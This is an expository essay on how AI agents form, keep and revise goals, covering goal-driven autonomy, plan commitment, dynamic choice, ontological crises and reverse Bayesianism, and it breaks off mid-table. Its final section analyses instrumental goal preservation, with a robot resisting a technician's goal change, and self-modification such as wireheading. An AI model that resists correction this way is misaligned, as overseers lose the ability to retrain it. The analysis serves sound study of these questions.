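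The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig applies the dispute to machines in *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020). Engineers call a self-driving car autonomous because it chooses its own actions, but someone else has set its goal. Totschnig calls an agent fully autonomous if it decides for itself what to aim at. Many writers on AI risk think that no rational agent would do this, because changing its final goal would make that goal less likely to be achieved. He disagrees, for the following reasons:

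1. An AI with general intelligence would understand the world, including its own constitution and history.
2. It would therefore understand what goals are.
3. A goal has force only because of some value or principle that it serves. Without one, it is moot.
4. So the AI would not pursue just any goal it was given, but would adopt one that seemed valid in light of the values it recognised.

Totschnig expects this to happen whether values come from the objective world, reason, the agent's evolution or its own will. He claims only that a fully autonomous AI is possible in principle, not that anyone could build one today.

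The move to the fourth step is the weak point, because an agent can understand that people think goals need a justification without being motivated by that thought. For example, a robot might explain perfectly why its delivery has become pointless and still make it. The third step is also what Hume denied about final goals, so it needs an argument that doesn't assume he was wrong.

It is also unclear what has changed when such an agent changes its goal. Replying to Totschnig in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, the computer scientist Louise Dennis (2020) describes his view as holding that a system's values control its changes of goal. But if the agent adopts and drops goals according to its values, the values are what it pursues for their own sake. Dropping a delivery that no longer helps any patient would then be an ordinary change of instrumental goal. Totschnig would have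 to show that the agent could revise its values too.

### Goal formation as an algorithm

Molineaux, Klenk and Aha (2010), in *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation*, turned goal formation into a procedure that a computer can run. Here is how its four steps would go for the courier robot:

1. **Detect a discrepancy.** The robot compares what it observes with what its plan predicted. At 9:40 it should be crossing the bridge, but it is standing still.
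2. **Explain it.** The robot looks for a cause. There may be a barrier across the road, or its motor may have failed.
3. **Formulate a goal.** If there is a barrier, it needs another crossing. If the motor has failed, it needs someone to collect the medicine.
4. **Rank the goals.** It decides whether the new goal should replace the old one, wait, or run alongside it.

The second step matters because the same observation calls for different goals depending on its cause. Some discrepancies call for no new goal. If the robot unexpectedly meets a brass band on the pavement, its prediction was wrong but its plan still works.

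Molineaux and his co-authors built an agent called ARTUE (Autonomous Response to Unexpected Events) and tested it as the captain of a ship in a navy training simulation. *Goal-driven Autonomy Without GDA* (McKenney and Ruml, 2023) describes the three test scenarios. In the first, the ship is identifying nearby vessels when a submarine attacks, and the agent adopts the goal of finding and destroying the submarine. In the second, the ship is carrying cargo when lightning strikes an iceberg and a severe storm begins, so the agent has to seek shelter and rescue people from a sinking ship. In the third, the agent hunts a submarine while clearing the mines the submarine lays.

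Molineaux and colleagues report that ARTUE performed well and that each of its components was necessary. In a 2013 follow-up, they found that an agent with this kind of goal reasoning did better than both an agent that planned once and one that kept replanning for its original goal. The second comparison is more interesting because an agent whose only goal is to deliver a ship's cargo can replan as often as it likes without ever deciding to rescue anybody.

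But ARTUE's designers decided for it that drowning sailors matter. They wrote rules for that particular setting that led from each kind of explanation to a goal, and they fixed how urgent each goal was. If something happens that no rule covers, the agent can detect and explain it and still have no new goal. ARTUE reasons about what has happened, but its choice of goal is closer to a stored response.

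### Could a good planner do the same job?

McKenney and Ruml think the separate machinery for goals is unnecessary. Their agent's only goal is to keep its total cost low. It commands a navy ship on a seven-by-seven grid and protects four cargo ships from up to three submarines, which it can detect only from a neighbouring square. Moving costs 1. A hit on the navy ship costs 10 and losing it costs 40, while a hit on a cargo ship costs 20 and losing one costs 80.

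The agent chooses its moves by hindsight optimization. It samples 30 possible worlds that fit what it has seen, each with the submarines in particular places. For each possible move, it finds the best continuation in every sampled world, looking five steps ahead, and averages the costs. Then it makes the move with the lowest average cost and repeats the process.

McKenney and Ruml compared this agent with several others on 200 random maps. It had lower costs than ships that patrolled a fixed rectangle and ships that patrolled but turned to help a cargo ship under attack. Only an agent that could see every submarine did better. The planner patrolled without being told to, because patrolling lowered the expected cost. In one run it believed there were no submarines and stayed still to save the cost of moving. When submarines attacked both cargo ships at once, it revised that belief and changed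 its behaviour.

McKenney and Ruml also question the earlier evidence. ARTUE gets worse without its goal-reasoning component, but a good agent with a different design might not need one. This objection is fair, although McKenney and Ruml did not run ARTUE itself. The patrolling ships only resemble the simple agents that Molineaux's team used for comparison.

This result suggests that much of what looks like forming new goals is good means-end reasoning from a sufficiently rich final goal. The designers still have to assign a value to everything that matters, and the ship would ignore drowning sailors if nobody had assigned a value to saving them.

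Hindsight optimization also tends to undervalue information, because it plans for each sampled world as if everything about that world were already known. A courier robot using it might rate a phone call to the ferry company no higher than waiting outside for the same length of time, since the plan for each sampled world already takes into account whether the ferry is running.

The navy ship has an advantage over most agents because its surroundings don't change while it deliberates, however long that takes.

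### Why settle on a plan at all?

Bratman's case for settled intentions begins from the fact that people can't instantly work out the best next action from everything they know. An agent that could do this would hardly need plans. A decision made calmly in advance is also often better than one made at a busy crossroads. Plans also let agents coordinate. If the clinic sends a nurse to meet the robot off the eleven o'clock ferry, she depends on the robot being on it. The robot also depends on its own later conduct, because buying a ticket wastes money if it will probably change its mind.

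On Bratman's account, deciding to do something includes a tendency not to reopen the question without cause. Bratman considers it rational for an agent not to reconsider on a particular occasion if its habits of reconsidering serve it well in the long run, even if reconsidering that time would have helped.

Richard Holton adds another reason in *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009). People form some intentions, which he calls resolutions, to withstand desires they expect to have later. Suppose you resolve to go running at six in the morning. At six, you may want to stay in bed and also sincerely judge that sleep would do you more good. Holton thinks that temptation often changes people's judgement in this way, so the moment of temptation is a bad time to reconsider a resolution.

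He suggests, as a rule of thumb, that you should tend not to reconsider a resolution when you face the temptation it was meant to overcome, such as staying in a warm bed instead of going for the run, or when your judgement is worse than it was when you made the resolution. You should tend to reconsider if your reasons for the resolution no longer hold, if circumstances are importantly different from what you expected, such as when you have sprained your ankle, or if you find a serious mistake in your original reasoning.

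The obvious objection is that it is irrational to keep a plan you wouldn't now choose. If the road now looks better than the ferry, the fact that the robot chose the ferry at nine doesn't make the ferry a better option. And if a decision were itself a reason to act, you could give yourself a reason to do something foolish just by deciding to do it. Bratman himself discussed this difficulty.

Bratman can reply that not reconsidering is different from reconsidering and then ignoring the answer. A robot that never reconsiders doesn't know that it would now prefer the road. If it reconsiders and finds the road better, even allowing for the wasted ticket and the waiting nurse, it should normally take the road. This answers the objection when the reason for settling on a plan is to save time. It helps less with temptation, because the runner may already know what they would conclude after a minute's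 thought. Holton has to say that the runner should discount that predicted judgement, which is reasonable only if there are grounds for trusting the judgement made in the evening more than the one made in the morning.

### Bold and cautious agents

Computer scientists have tested how firmly an agent should hold to its plans. *Introducing the Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) describes a simulated grid on which a robot steers around obstacles and pushes tiles into holes, earning points for each hole it fills. Holes and other objects appear and disappear while the robot is thinking, and the experimenter sets how fast this happens.

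*Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (Kinny and Georgeff, 1991) used a simplified Tileworld to compare "bold" agents, which finish their current plan before reconsidering, with "cautious" agents, which reconsider at every opportunity. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious ones spent their time confirming that their plans were still good. In a quickly changing world, cautious agents did better because the bold ones kept heading for target holes that had disappeared.

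Martha Pollack's *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy* then reported a larger experiment with a more complex version of the task. The robot now had to refuel, could stockpile tiles, and earned more for using tiles that matched the shape of the hole. Pollack tested 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 trials of each combination.

Pollack's strongly committed agents generally did better, and the most committed agent scored higher on average than the least committed at every rate of change. The gap was clearest at a middling rate, where it was about seven times its standard error. In the slowest and fastest worlds, it was too small to distinguish from chance. Pollack's explanation is that as change speeds up, more new options appear and there is less time to think about them, so an agent does better to ignore most of them. But in a very fast world an agent completes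 only a few tasks, so missing a good opportunity matters more.

Both experiments found that commitment can be useful, but only Kinny and Georgeff found that cautious agents did better than bold ones when the world changed quickly. The difference may come from what the committed agents ignored. Pollack's agents filtered out new options that conflicted with their current plan, unless one seemed important enough to override the filter. Passing up a new hole is usually a smaller mistake than heading for one that no longer exists, and Kinny and Georgeff's bold agents can make both mistakes.

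If that is right, a committed agent should keep watching the few facts that its plan depends on and ignore most of the rest. The robot on its way to the dock should check that the ferry is still running, but needn't look up every other way to cross the river. But both experiments used an artificial grid, so they are better evidence about which factors matter than about how committed a real robot should be.

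### When is it worth replanning?

Suppose that replanning costs 1 and following an outdated plan costs 10. Let $p$ be the chance that the plan is outdated. If the robot carries on, it expects to lose $10p$, and if it replans, it loses 1. So it should replan when

$$10p > 1, \quad \text{that is, when } p > 0.1$$

In general, an agent should replan when the probability that its present plan is flawed exceeds the effort of replanning divided by the loss that replanning would prevent. It should therefore often replan even though its present plan is probably fine.

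The chance that a plan is outdated grows with time. This table shows how many whole minutes it takes to pass 0.1 if the agent learns nothing in the meantime:

| Chance that the plan goes out of date in any one minute | Minutes until the chance exceeds 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 106 |
| 1% | 11 |
| 5% | 3 |

This calculation assumes that a new plan would avoid the whole loss. If the bridge is closed and the best alternative still gets the medicine there late, with a loss of 6, replanning reduces the loss by only 4 and the threshold rises to 0.25. If the robot has no alternative, it gains nothing by replanning, however sure it is that the plan has failed.

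A new plan can also go out of date while the agent is working it out. If the chance of that is $s$, replanning has an expected loss of $1 + 10s$, and the robot should replan only when $p > 0.1 + s$. Faster change raises both $p$ and $s$, so an agent in a fast-changing world shouldn't necessarily replan more often.

It is often cheaper to check a plan than to replace it. Suppose the robot can glance at the ferry company's notice board at a cost of 0.1 and learn for certain whether its plan still works. It then pays for a new plan only if it needs one. The glance is worth the trouble when

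$$p \times (10 - 1) > 0.1$$

or when $p$ is above about 0.011. An agent with a good cheap check can afford to look often and replan rarely, which is roughly what the first step of goal-driven autonomy allows.

The hard part is knowing $p$, because an agent that is used to stable conditions will put it too low.

### Ulysses and the Sirens

Plans can go wrong because the world changes, but also because the agent's preferences change or because it makes its choices one at a time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) uses the term "dynamic choice problem" for a series of choices that serves someone badly even though each choice seems to serve them well. A robot at a closed bridge might have this problem if it keeps deciding to wait one more minute. Each wait is short and the bridge might open, but sixty of them use up the morning.

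The standard example is Ulysses, who has to sail past the Sirens. Their song makes sailors steer towards them and die. Before he sets out, Ulysses might value the possible outcomes like this:

| Outcome | Value to Ulysses before he sails |
|---|---|
| He hears the song untied and sails on | 10 |
| He hears the song tied to the mast | 8 |
| He takes another route and never hears it | 5 |
| He steers towards the Sirens | 0 |

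He also knows that once he hears the song, he will want to steer towards the Sirens more than anything else.

A naive chooser picks the plan that looks best now without asking whether he will carry it out. A naive Ulysses would sail past the Sirens without being tied to the mast, intending to stay on course. When he heard their song, he would change his mind, steer toward them and die.

A sophisticated chooser predicts what he will do later and works backwards. If he sails untied, he will steer towards the Sirens, so that option is really worth 0. The best remaining option is to be tied to the mast, which is worth 8. This reasoning rests on the principle that each choice should depend only on the consequences that are still possible. The economist Peter Hammond, who analysed naive and sophisticated choice in the 1970s, later defended that principle.

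A resolute chooser adopts the best plan and sticks to it because it was the plan. Ulysses would sail past untied and enjoy the full 10. Edward McClennen defended this policy on practical grounds in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). He argued that a sophisticated chooser gives up some of the payoff to be tied up, as protection from his own later choices, while an agent that can hold to a plan needs no ropes and does better by its own standards.

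Hammond's principle implies that resolute Ulysses makes a mistake by sticking to his plan once the song begins. By then he prefers to steer towards the Sirens, and his earlier plan doesn't change the consequences still open to him. This is the same objection raised earlier against settled intentions. McClennen replies that agents who accept it predictably do worse, even by the preferences they had when they were planning.

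Resolution also doesn't help an agent that can't carry it out. In the story the song overwhelms everyone, so an untied Ulysses who trusted his own resolve would end up where the naive one does. In a milder case he might hold out with probability $r$. Sailing untied then has an expected value of $10r$, which is better than being tied to the mast only if $r$ is above 0.8. An agent that overestimates $r$ may therefore sail untied when it would do better tied to the mast.

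Preferences can also reverse without outside influence. Many people would rather have £3,000 for certain than an 80% chance of £4,000, but would rather have a 20% chance of £4,000 than a 25% chance of £3,000. These preferences violate the independence axiom of expected utility theory, which roughly requires that your preference between two options stay the same when both are mixed with the same chance of something else.

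Now this person plays a game with a 25% chance of reaching a second round, where they can take either £3,000 or the 80% gamble. At the start, gambling in the second round offers a 20% chance of £4,000 (0.25 × 0.8), so they plan to gamble. But if they reach the second round, they prefer the certain £3,000. The naive chooser switches to the £3,000. The sophisticated chooser foresees the switch and might pay a few pounds beforehand to rule it out. The resolute chooser gambles as planned without paying.

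Rabinowicz (2020), in *Between Sophistication and Resolution*, considers agents of this kind and favours a third policy, which he calls wise choice. Unlike sophisticated choice, it does not assume that we can determine what is rational at a later stage by looking at that stage in isolation, so the second-round player may take into account that the choice is part of a larger game.

Resolute choice is most dangerous when an agent can't tell a temptation from a relevant fact. Suppose someone has been sending the courier robot false orders, so the dispatcher tells it to ignore all messages until it has made the delivery. A genuine message then reports that the patients have moved to the hospital. If the robot sticks to its resolution, it will drive to an empty building. Ulysses protected his crew more selectively by putting wax in their ears, which blocked the Sirens' song but still let them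 see the rocks.

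## What happens to a goal when the agent's picture of the world changes?

Suppose the robot does read the message and learns that the clinic has merged with the hospital. Its final goal is still to have the medicine at the clinic by noon, but its new map shows only a ward with the patients in it, a pharmacy and an empty building.

An agent's ontology is the things and properties that its world model contains. The agent faces an ontological crisis when its new ontology leaves out something its goal refers to. This differs from an ordinary setback. If the clinic had moved across the street, the robot would only need a new route, and if it had burned down, the robot would know that it had failed. In an ontological crisis, the robot can't tell which outcomes would count as success, so it can't compare its plans.

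When an agent's picture of the world changes, the effect on its goal depends on how the designers wrote that goal. *Ontological crisis in humans*, an essay on LessWrong, describes a hypothetical robot that collects loose change around a house until a prankster replaces its model of everyday objects with one based on particle physics. The formula for the robot's goal takes a list of objects with shapes and colours as input, so the program crashes when it receives particles instead.

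*GIFT* (2026), a paper on robots that learn what people want from demonstrations, warns that a learned reward function may give arbitrary or misleading values to states containing anything absent from its training. A courier robot with such a goal might rate the pharmacy highly because its door looks like the old clinic's. Unlike a crash, this mistake would produce no error message to show that something was wrong.

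An agent might also be unable to accept the new picture. The Arbital page *Ontology identification problem* describes a machine built to make as much diamond as possible, with diamond defined as carbon atoms that each bond to four others. Its designers know about atoms but not nuclei, and they let it consider only hypotheses in which atoms are the basic ingredients of the universe. When experiments reveal quantum effects, the simplest hypothesis it can still consider is that a giant computer made of basic atoms is simulating quantum physics and feeding the results to the machine's camera. The machine would then try to make diamond outside the simulation.

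### De Blanc's translation method

Designers could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of the agent's sensor readings, which its ontology always includes. But designers usually care about the world rather than the readings, and an agent may be able to manipulate its readings. For example, a robot whose goal is to see a signed receipt could forge one. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) therefore looked for a way to translate a goal about the world from an old model into a new one.

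Both models have a finite number of states, which the agent can't observe directly. Each action moves the model from one state to another with fixed probabilities, and each state produces sensor readings with fixed probabilities. The old goal is a utility function $U$ over the old states. De Blanc's method finds a map $\varphi$ that says, for each new state $s$, how likely it is to correspond to each old state $o$. The value of the new state is then the average

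$$U_{\text{new}}(s) = \sum_{o} \varphi(o \mid s)\, U(o)$$

The names of the states play no part in choosing the map, since a new model may use entirely different names. The method relies on how the states behave. It adds a second map $\psi$ from old states to new ones, and asks that each model be able to stand in for the other. You take a new state, translate it into the old model, let the old model predict the effect of an action, and translate the result back. The answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should also predict similar sensor readings. The method therefore chooses the two maps that minimise

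$$\sum_x D(T_1^x \,\|\, \psi T_0^x \varphi) + \sum_x D(T_0^x \,\|\, \varphi T_1^x \psi) + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\varphi) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1\psi)$$

Here $T_0^x$ and $T_1^x$ contain the old and new models' probabilities of moving between states after action $x$, and $A_0$ and $A_1$ contain their probabilities of each sensor reading. $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one set of probabilities predicts events drawn from another set. It is zero when the two sets are the same.

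De Blanc tried this on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four cells, and wants to stand in the one at the right end. It can step left or right, and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells. A computer search found this map:

| New cell | Corresponding old cell |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) |
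| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 with probability 0.503, 3 with probability 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) |

The old goal gave the right end a value of 1 and every other cell 0. After translation, it gives the new right end a value of 1 and the other four cells 0, as most people would expect.

The match is imperfect in the middle cell. Suppose the agent is there and steps right. In the old model, this corresponds to starting in cell 2 or 3 and ending in cell 3 or 4. Translating that result back into the new model gives a probability of 0.50 for the right end, 0.36 for the fourth cell and 0.14 for the middle, but the step actually always takes the agent to the fourth cell.

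This does no harm when the goal is the right end, which the agent can recognise by sight. But suppose the goal had been the third of the four cells. The translated goal gives the fourth new cell a value of 1 and the middle cell about 0.5, so the agent goes to the fourth. That is correct if the designers wanted it one step from the right end, and wrong if they wanted it two steps from the left end. These were the same cell in the old corridor, so the old goal fits both readings equally well.

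The method can also confuse two states if the agent could never detect which one it is in. Suppose the courier robot's old model distinguishes a good vial of medicine from one that spoiled before loading, but none of the robot's sensors or actions would ever reveal which one it is carrying. Swapping the two states doesn't change de Blanc's score, so the search could return the swapped map, and the robot would then value delivering spoiled medicine.

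The search is also unreliable. It starts from random maps and improves them step by step, and it got stuck at several different solutions. De Blanc reports the best of ten runs, so an agent that stopped after one run might have adopted a different goal. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It covers only models with finitely many states, assumes that the agent keeps the same sensors and actions, and takes too much computation for large models.

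### Goals about things that survive the change

People rarely have this kind of crisis when their understanding of physics changes. *Embedded Agency* (2019) argues that this is because our values concern high-level things such as tables and chairs, so we can keep those values even when our understanding of what lies underneath changes radically. If the dispatcher had told the robot to get the medicine to the patients, the merger would have caused no crisis, because the new map still has patients on it.

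The old features don't have to appear in the new model under their own names, as long as the agent can calculate them. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) defines an exact version of this. If $\hat\lambda$ lists the new features of a course of events and $\lambda$ lists the old ones, a linear ontology translation is a fixed linear rule $\Psi$ with

$$\lambda = \Psi \hat\lambda$$

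For example, the old feature "patients treated" might be the sum of the new features "ward patients treated" and "home patients treated". A goal that gives 3 points for each patient treated then becomes one that gives 3 points for each ward patient treated and 3 for each home patient treated. The old goal can't be translated this way if it depended on which building the medicine was in and the new model doesn't record buildings.

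*Natural Latents* (2025) gives conditions under which a concept is guaranteed to carry over to another agent's model of the same environment. Roughly, the concept must account for everything that separate parts of the environment reveal about each other, and each part must be enough to identify it. The temperature of a bath fits fairly well, because you can measure it at either end, and once you know it, examining the water at one end teaches you little more about the water at the other. If a concept nearly meets these conditions, the guarantee still holds approximately. However, the guarantee covers only models that make the same predictions about what the agents observe, and an agent often changes its model because the old one made a wrong prediction.

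Designers who choose stable features in advance also have to guess which ones will last. *Ontological crisis in humans* suggests that people keep their everyday model, which contains themselves, other people and objects, and use formulas from physics when they need a better prediction, so they don't have to translate their goals into a new model. According to the essay, this may no longer work if minds could be copied or merged. For example, someone who wants every person's opinion to count equally would need to know how many votes a person with a million copies gets, and the everyday model provides no way to decide.

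### Uncertainty about what the goal meant

An agent could instead treat its instructions as evidence about what someone wanted. Suppose the robot assigns probability 0.5 to "the clinic" meaning the ward, 0.3 to the pharmacy and 0.2 to the old building. If it goes to the ward, it has a 0.5 chance of doing what the dispatcher intended. If it can phone the dispatcher, losing 0.05 to the delay, its chance rises to 0.95. Arbital similarly recommends asking the programmers instead of pursuing a weighted mixture of the possible meanings, especially when those meanings call for different plans.

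*OPINE-World* (2026) describes a working system that keeps its goal open in this way. The system plays ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games that come without instructions. As it plays, it revises its list of the game's objects and their properties, and records candidate goals as unresolved hypotheses alongside a program that calculates reward. Each game has a correct goal for the system to find, whereas the robot may have no earlier intention to discover, because the dispatcher may never have thought about a merger when giving the order. The dispatcher can still decide now what the goal should be.

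Asking also requires the agent to find the person it should ask. If its instructions define a programmer as something made of carbon atoms and its new model contains only quantum fields, it can't use that definition to find one. A commenter on the Arbital page replies that the agent must have learned what a programmer is in the first place, and can use the same process to work out what programmers are under the new physics. This seems right for concepts an agent learns from experience, but it helps less when someone has written the definition by hand, as in the diamond example. The commenter thinks nobody should build an agent that way.

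### Translation as a value judgement

More information about the world may not settle what the old goal covers. Arbital asks whether the diamond machine should count carbon-14, which has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon. It forms the same chemical bonds, but the machine had no preference about neutrons before it knew they existed. Arbital compares this to the question of how much to care about chimpanzees. We might know exactly how a chimpanzee's brain and abilities differ from ours and still disagree about whether it counts as having what we value in a person.

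Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* proposes that if something an agent values turns out to consist of something else, the agent should by default value that in the same way. Someone who cares about warmth and learns that heat is the disordered motion of particles should go on caring about warmth, now understood as that motion. This default is harder to apply if the person also counted the heat of chilli peppers as warmth, because the two have different physical causes. They may then decide to value both or to stop treating them alike.

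The page says that logic doesn't compel anyone to accept the default, because a person who stopped caring about warmth altogether would be just as consistent as one who valued moving particles. It argues only that someone who is still undecided has little reason to prefer caring about nothing. *Ontological crisis in humans*, by contrast, says there may be no principled way to translate human values, since evolution put our everyday models together piecemeal.

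If translation does involve values, an automatic method needs a source for them. The discussion of *Implications of automated ontology identification* raises this problem for systems that would learn to translate from people's answers to purely factual questions. De Blanc's method has the same problem, because its score uses the probabilities in the two models but not the utilities. The 0.5 it gave to the middle cell is a judgement about what the agent should want, but no one considered whether that judgement was good.

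If translating a goal to fit a new picture of the world is a value judgement, someone must be able to make that judgement. The dispatcher can make it for the robot. An agent acting alone would have to decide for itself how its goal applies to the new cases. This differs from deliberately replacing its final goal, because the agent is still trying to be faithful to the old one.

### Possibilities that the agent never conceived

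In the corridor, the agent received a complete new model. An agent may instead learn of a single new possibility and have to revise its probabilities itself. The standard rule for learning, conditionalisation, says that after learning $A$, your probability for $B$ should be

$$P_{\text{new}}(B) = \frac{P(A \text{ and } B)}{P(A)}$$

This rule redistributes probability among possibilities the agent has already listed. Suppose the robot has only considered arriving on time or late, so it gives "on time or late" a probability of 1. That probability stays at 1 whatever the robot learns by this rule. If the robot then discovers that medicine can freeze on the way and become useless, the rule leaves no probability for this outcome.

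Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2013, propose a rule for such discoveries. They build the list of possible states from the actions available and the outcomes that each could have. With two crossings and two outcomes there are four states. A third outcome raises the number to nine. The old states should then keep their probabilities in the same ratios:

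$$\frac{P_{\text{new}}(s)}{P_{\text{new}}(s')} = \frac{P_{\text{old}}(s)}{P_{\text{old}}(s')}$$

Suppose the robot gives the new states a total probability of 0.2. Each old probability then shrinks by a fifth:

| By bridge | By ferry | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| On time | On time | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| On time | Late | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Late | On time | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Late | Late | 0.10 | 0.08 |
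| Five new states, with freezing by one or both routes | | 0 | 0.20 |

Karni and Vierø derive the rule from assumptions about the agent's choices. Before the discovery, the robot should be indifferent between a bet that pays 1 unit of utility if both routes are late and a bet that pays 0.25 if both are on time, since 0.1 × 1 = 0.4 × 0.25. Karni and Vierø assume that the discovery doesn't change how the agent ranks gambles over the old outcomes, or its preference between two options that pay the same as each other in every new state. If the two bets meet that condition, the robot must still be indifferent between them, so both routes being late must still be a quarter as likely as both being on time.

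They apply the same idea to newly discovered actions, which divide each old state into several, and to newly discovered links between familiar actions and outcomes. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, without realising that the mosquitoes that carry yellow fever bred in the bowls. The doctors knew about the bowls and the fever but assigned zero probability to a link between them, and conditionalisation can never raise a probability from zero.

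The rule doesn't determine the total of 0.2 or how to divide it, and the division can change the robot's decision. Before the discovery, the bridge had a 0.7 chance of being on time and the ferry 0.6. If the medicine can freeze only on the ferry, the bridge can still have a 0.7 chance while the ferry's falls to 0.48. If it can freeze only on the bridge, the bridge's chance falls to 0.56 while the ferry's can stay at 0.6, and the robot should switch to the ferry. *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* (Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum, 2021) adds an assumption that narrows down the new probabilities.

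The rule also doesn't determine how bad it is for the medicine to freeze. The agent keeps its utilities for old outcomes but needs a utility for the new one. A robot that values only punctual delivery may see no difference between frozen medicine and good medicine, so even with perfect probabilities it still has to extend its goal to cover the new outcome.

### When a discovery changes the old comparisons

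Keeping the old ratios between probabilities seems reasonable when a discovery has no bearing on them. Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, argue that many discoveries do bear on them. In one of their examples, you see your partner, who said she was working late, go into your best friend's house, and you conclude that they are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for you, a possibility you had never considered. An affair now seems less likely relative to the possibility that they are just warm friends.

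Suppose you had given a probability of 0.8 to two people having an affair, 0.1 to their being warm friends and 0.1 to their being mere acquaintances. You now think there is an even chance that they are planning a party, and that they must be warm friends if they are. If they are not, your original probabilities still apply. The probability of an affair becomes 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and that of warm friendship becomes 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.55. An affair was eight times as likely as warm friendship, but friendship is now the more likely explanation.

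This calculation does preserve your old probabilities on the assumption that there is no party. Steele and Stefánsson call the principle that such probabilities should be preserved Awareness Rigidity. They leave open whether it always holds when a discovery adds new alternatives, but reject it for discoveries that divide up the old ones. Suppose you are going to a foreign film and consider a thriller and a comedy equally likely. Then it occurs to you that the language could be easy or difficult. Knowing the cinema's owner, you put the chance of easy language at 0.8, and you expect a thriller with probability 0.7 if the language is easy and 0.3 if it is difficult. The probability of a thriller rises from 0.5 to 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62, even though you have neither ruled out an old possibility nor added a new genre.

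A defender of reverse Bayesianism can divide the change into two steps. The agent first adds the new possibility, keeping the ratios between the probabilities of the old ones, and then revises those ratios by conventional updating. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) models how a person can follow reverse Bayesianism and still report different ratios afterwards, because the reported beliefs also reflect the second step. Steele and Stefánsson find that step artificial, since nothing new seems to happen between the two. Even if the defence succeeds, it leaves the most useful part of the reasoning to the second step, which reverse Bayesianism doesn't cover.

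Other researchers have loosened the rule. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) allow a discovery to rule out some of the old states. Schipper (2025) considers an agent that is slightly unsure of its original probabilities and may switch to a different set when it learns of something new. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, argues that we first need a theory of how the list of possibilities changes. Steele and Stefánsson accept that the old ratios should stay the same for any two possibilities that the discovery doesn't help to compare. To apply this, an agent has to judge what the discovery is relevant to, which the rule doesn't specify.

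An agent can also prepare by reserving some probability for "something I haven't thought of". Steele and Stefánsson doubt that rationality requires this, and question whether an agent can make good sense of a category whose contents it can't describe. But Karni and Vierø (2016) model agents that expect to discover things they haven't thought of, and that assign a utility to outcomes they can't yet imagine. A robot that reserved some probability in this way might set off earlier or keep a spare vial at the depot, but it would have no reason to pack a blanket for the medicine until it learned that medicine can freeze.

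## Would a rational agent keep its final goals?

A robot that works out what "the clinic" means after a merger is still trying to follow its old goal. Suppose a technician offers to change that goal from delivering medicine to delivering flowers for a florist. If the robot refuses, it expects to deliver 20 more vials this month and no flowers. If it agrees, it expects to deliver 30 bouquets, plus 2 vials when the florist lends it out.

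The robot refuses the change because it has to decide while its goal is still to deliver medicine, and the change would mean delivering 18 fewer vials. A robot that already wanted to deliver flowers would welcome the change.

### The argument for goal preservation

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008) that a rational agent would try to keep its goals. He imagined an agent that loves books and faces an arsonist who wants to change its goal so that it enjoys burning them. The agent would judge that future terrible by its present standards, so it would go to great lengths to prevent the change. Bostrom gave the same reason in *The Superintelligent Will*, where he wrote that an agent is more likely to promote its present final goals in the future if it still has them then.

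Goal preservation means acting to stop anyone, including yourself, from changing your present final goals. Omohundro and Bostrom both expect agents with very different final goals to do this. A robot that wanted to deliver flowers would resist a switch to medicine for the same reason that the courier robot resists a switch to flowers. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same instrumental goals.

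Bostrom thought goal preservation was in a sense more basic than survival. If a robot whose goal is to deliver medicine is scrapped and another with the same goal replaces it, the medicine still arrives, whereas it doesn't if the first robot survives but its goal changes to delivering flowers.

The argument also implies a limit on how much an agent would sacrifice to keep its goal. If the technician is certain to come, the robot should be willing to give up to 18 vials' worth of time to avoid the change. If the chance is only 10%, it should give up no more than 1.8 vials' worth.

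An agent with several final goals may not resist at all. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that something can help an agent achieve one final goal without helping it achieve its final goals as a whole. The paper makes this point about self-preservation, but it applies here too. If the robot also values cooperating with technicians as much as it values 25 vials, agreeing is worth 27 vials to it and refusing is worth 20.

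In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to ask what agents would do if their desires were random. He finds that instrumental rationality still biases them towards preserving those desires. This bias makes goal preservation more likely across many possible agents, but we can't infer from it what any particular agent will do.

### Agents that would change their own goals

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) put Omohundro's argument into mathematical form and found agents for which it fails. In their model, every action includes both what the agent does in the world and its choice of utility function for the next step, which can be the one it already has.

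A utility function gives each step a score from 0 to 1, and later steps count for less. Everitt and colleagues call an agent "realistic" if it values an action at time $t$ by

$$Q = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma^{\,k-t}\,u_t(\text{history up to step } k)\right]$$

Here $u_t$ is the utility function the agent has now, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that shrinks the value of later steps. The agent calculates the expectation knowing that it will behave differently if it changes its utility function.

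An "ignorant" agent also judges the future by its present utility function, $u_t$, but it assumes that modifying itself will not change how it behaves. A "hedonistic" agent instead judges each future step by the utility function it will have at that point, $u_{k+1}$.

Suppose the courier robot scores 0.6 on an average day and $\gamma$ is 0.9. It discovers a command that would set its utility function to 1 whatever happens. After giving the command it would finish today's round, and from tomorrow it would sit in the depot, because nothing it did could raise its score. The three kinds of agent would value the options like this:

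| Kind of agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of giving the command |
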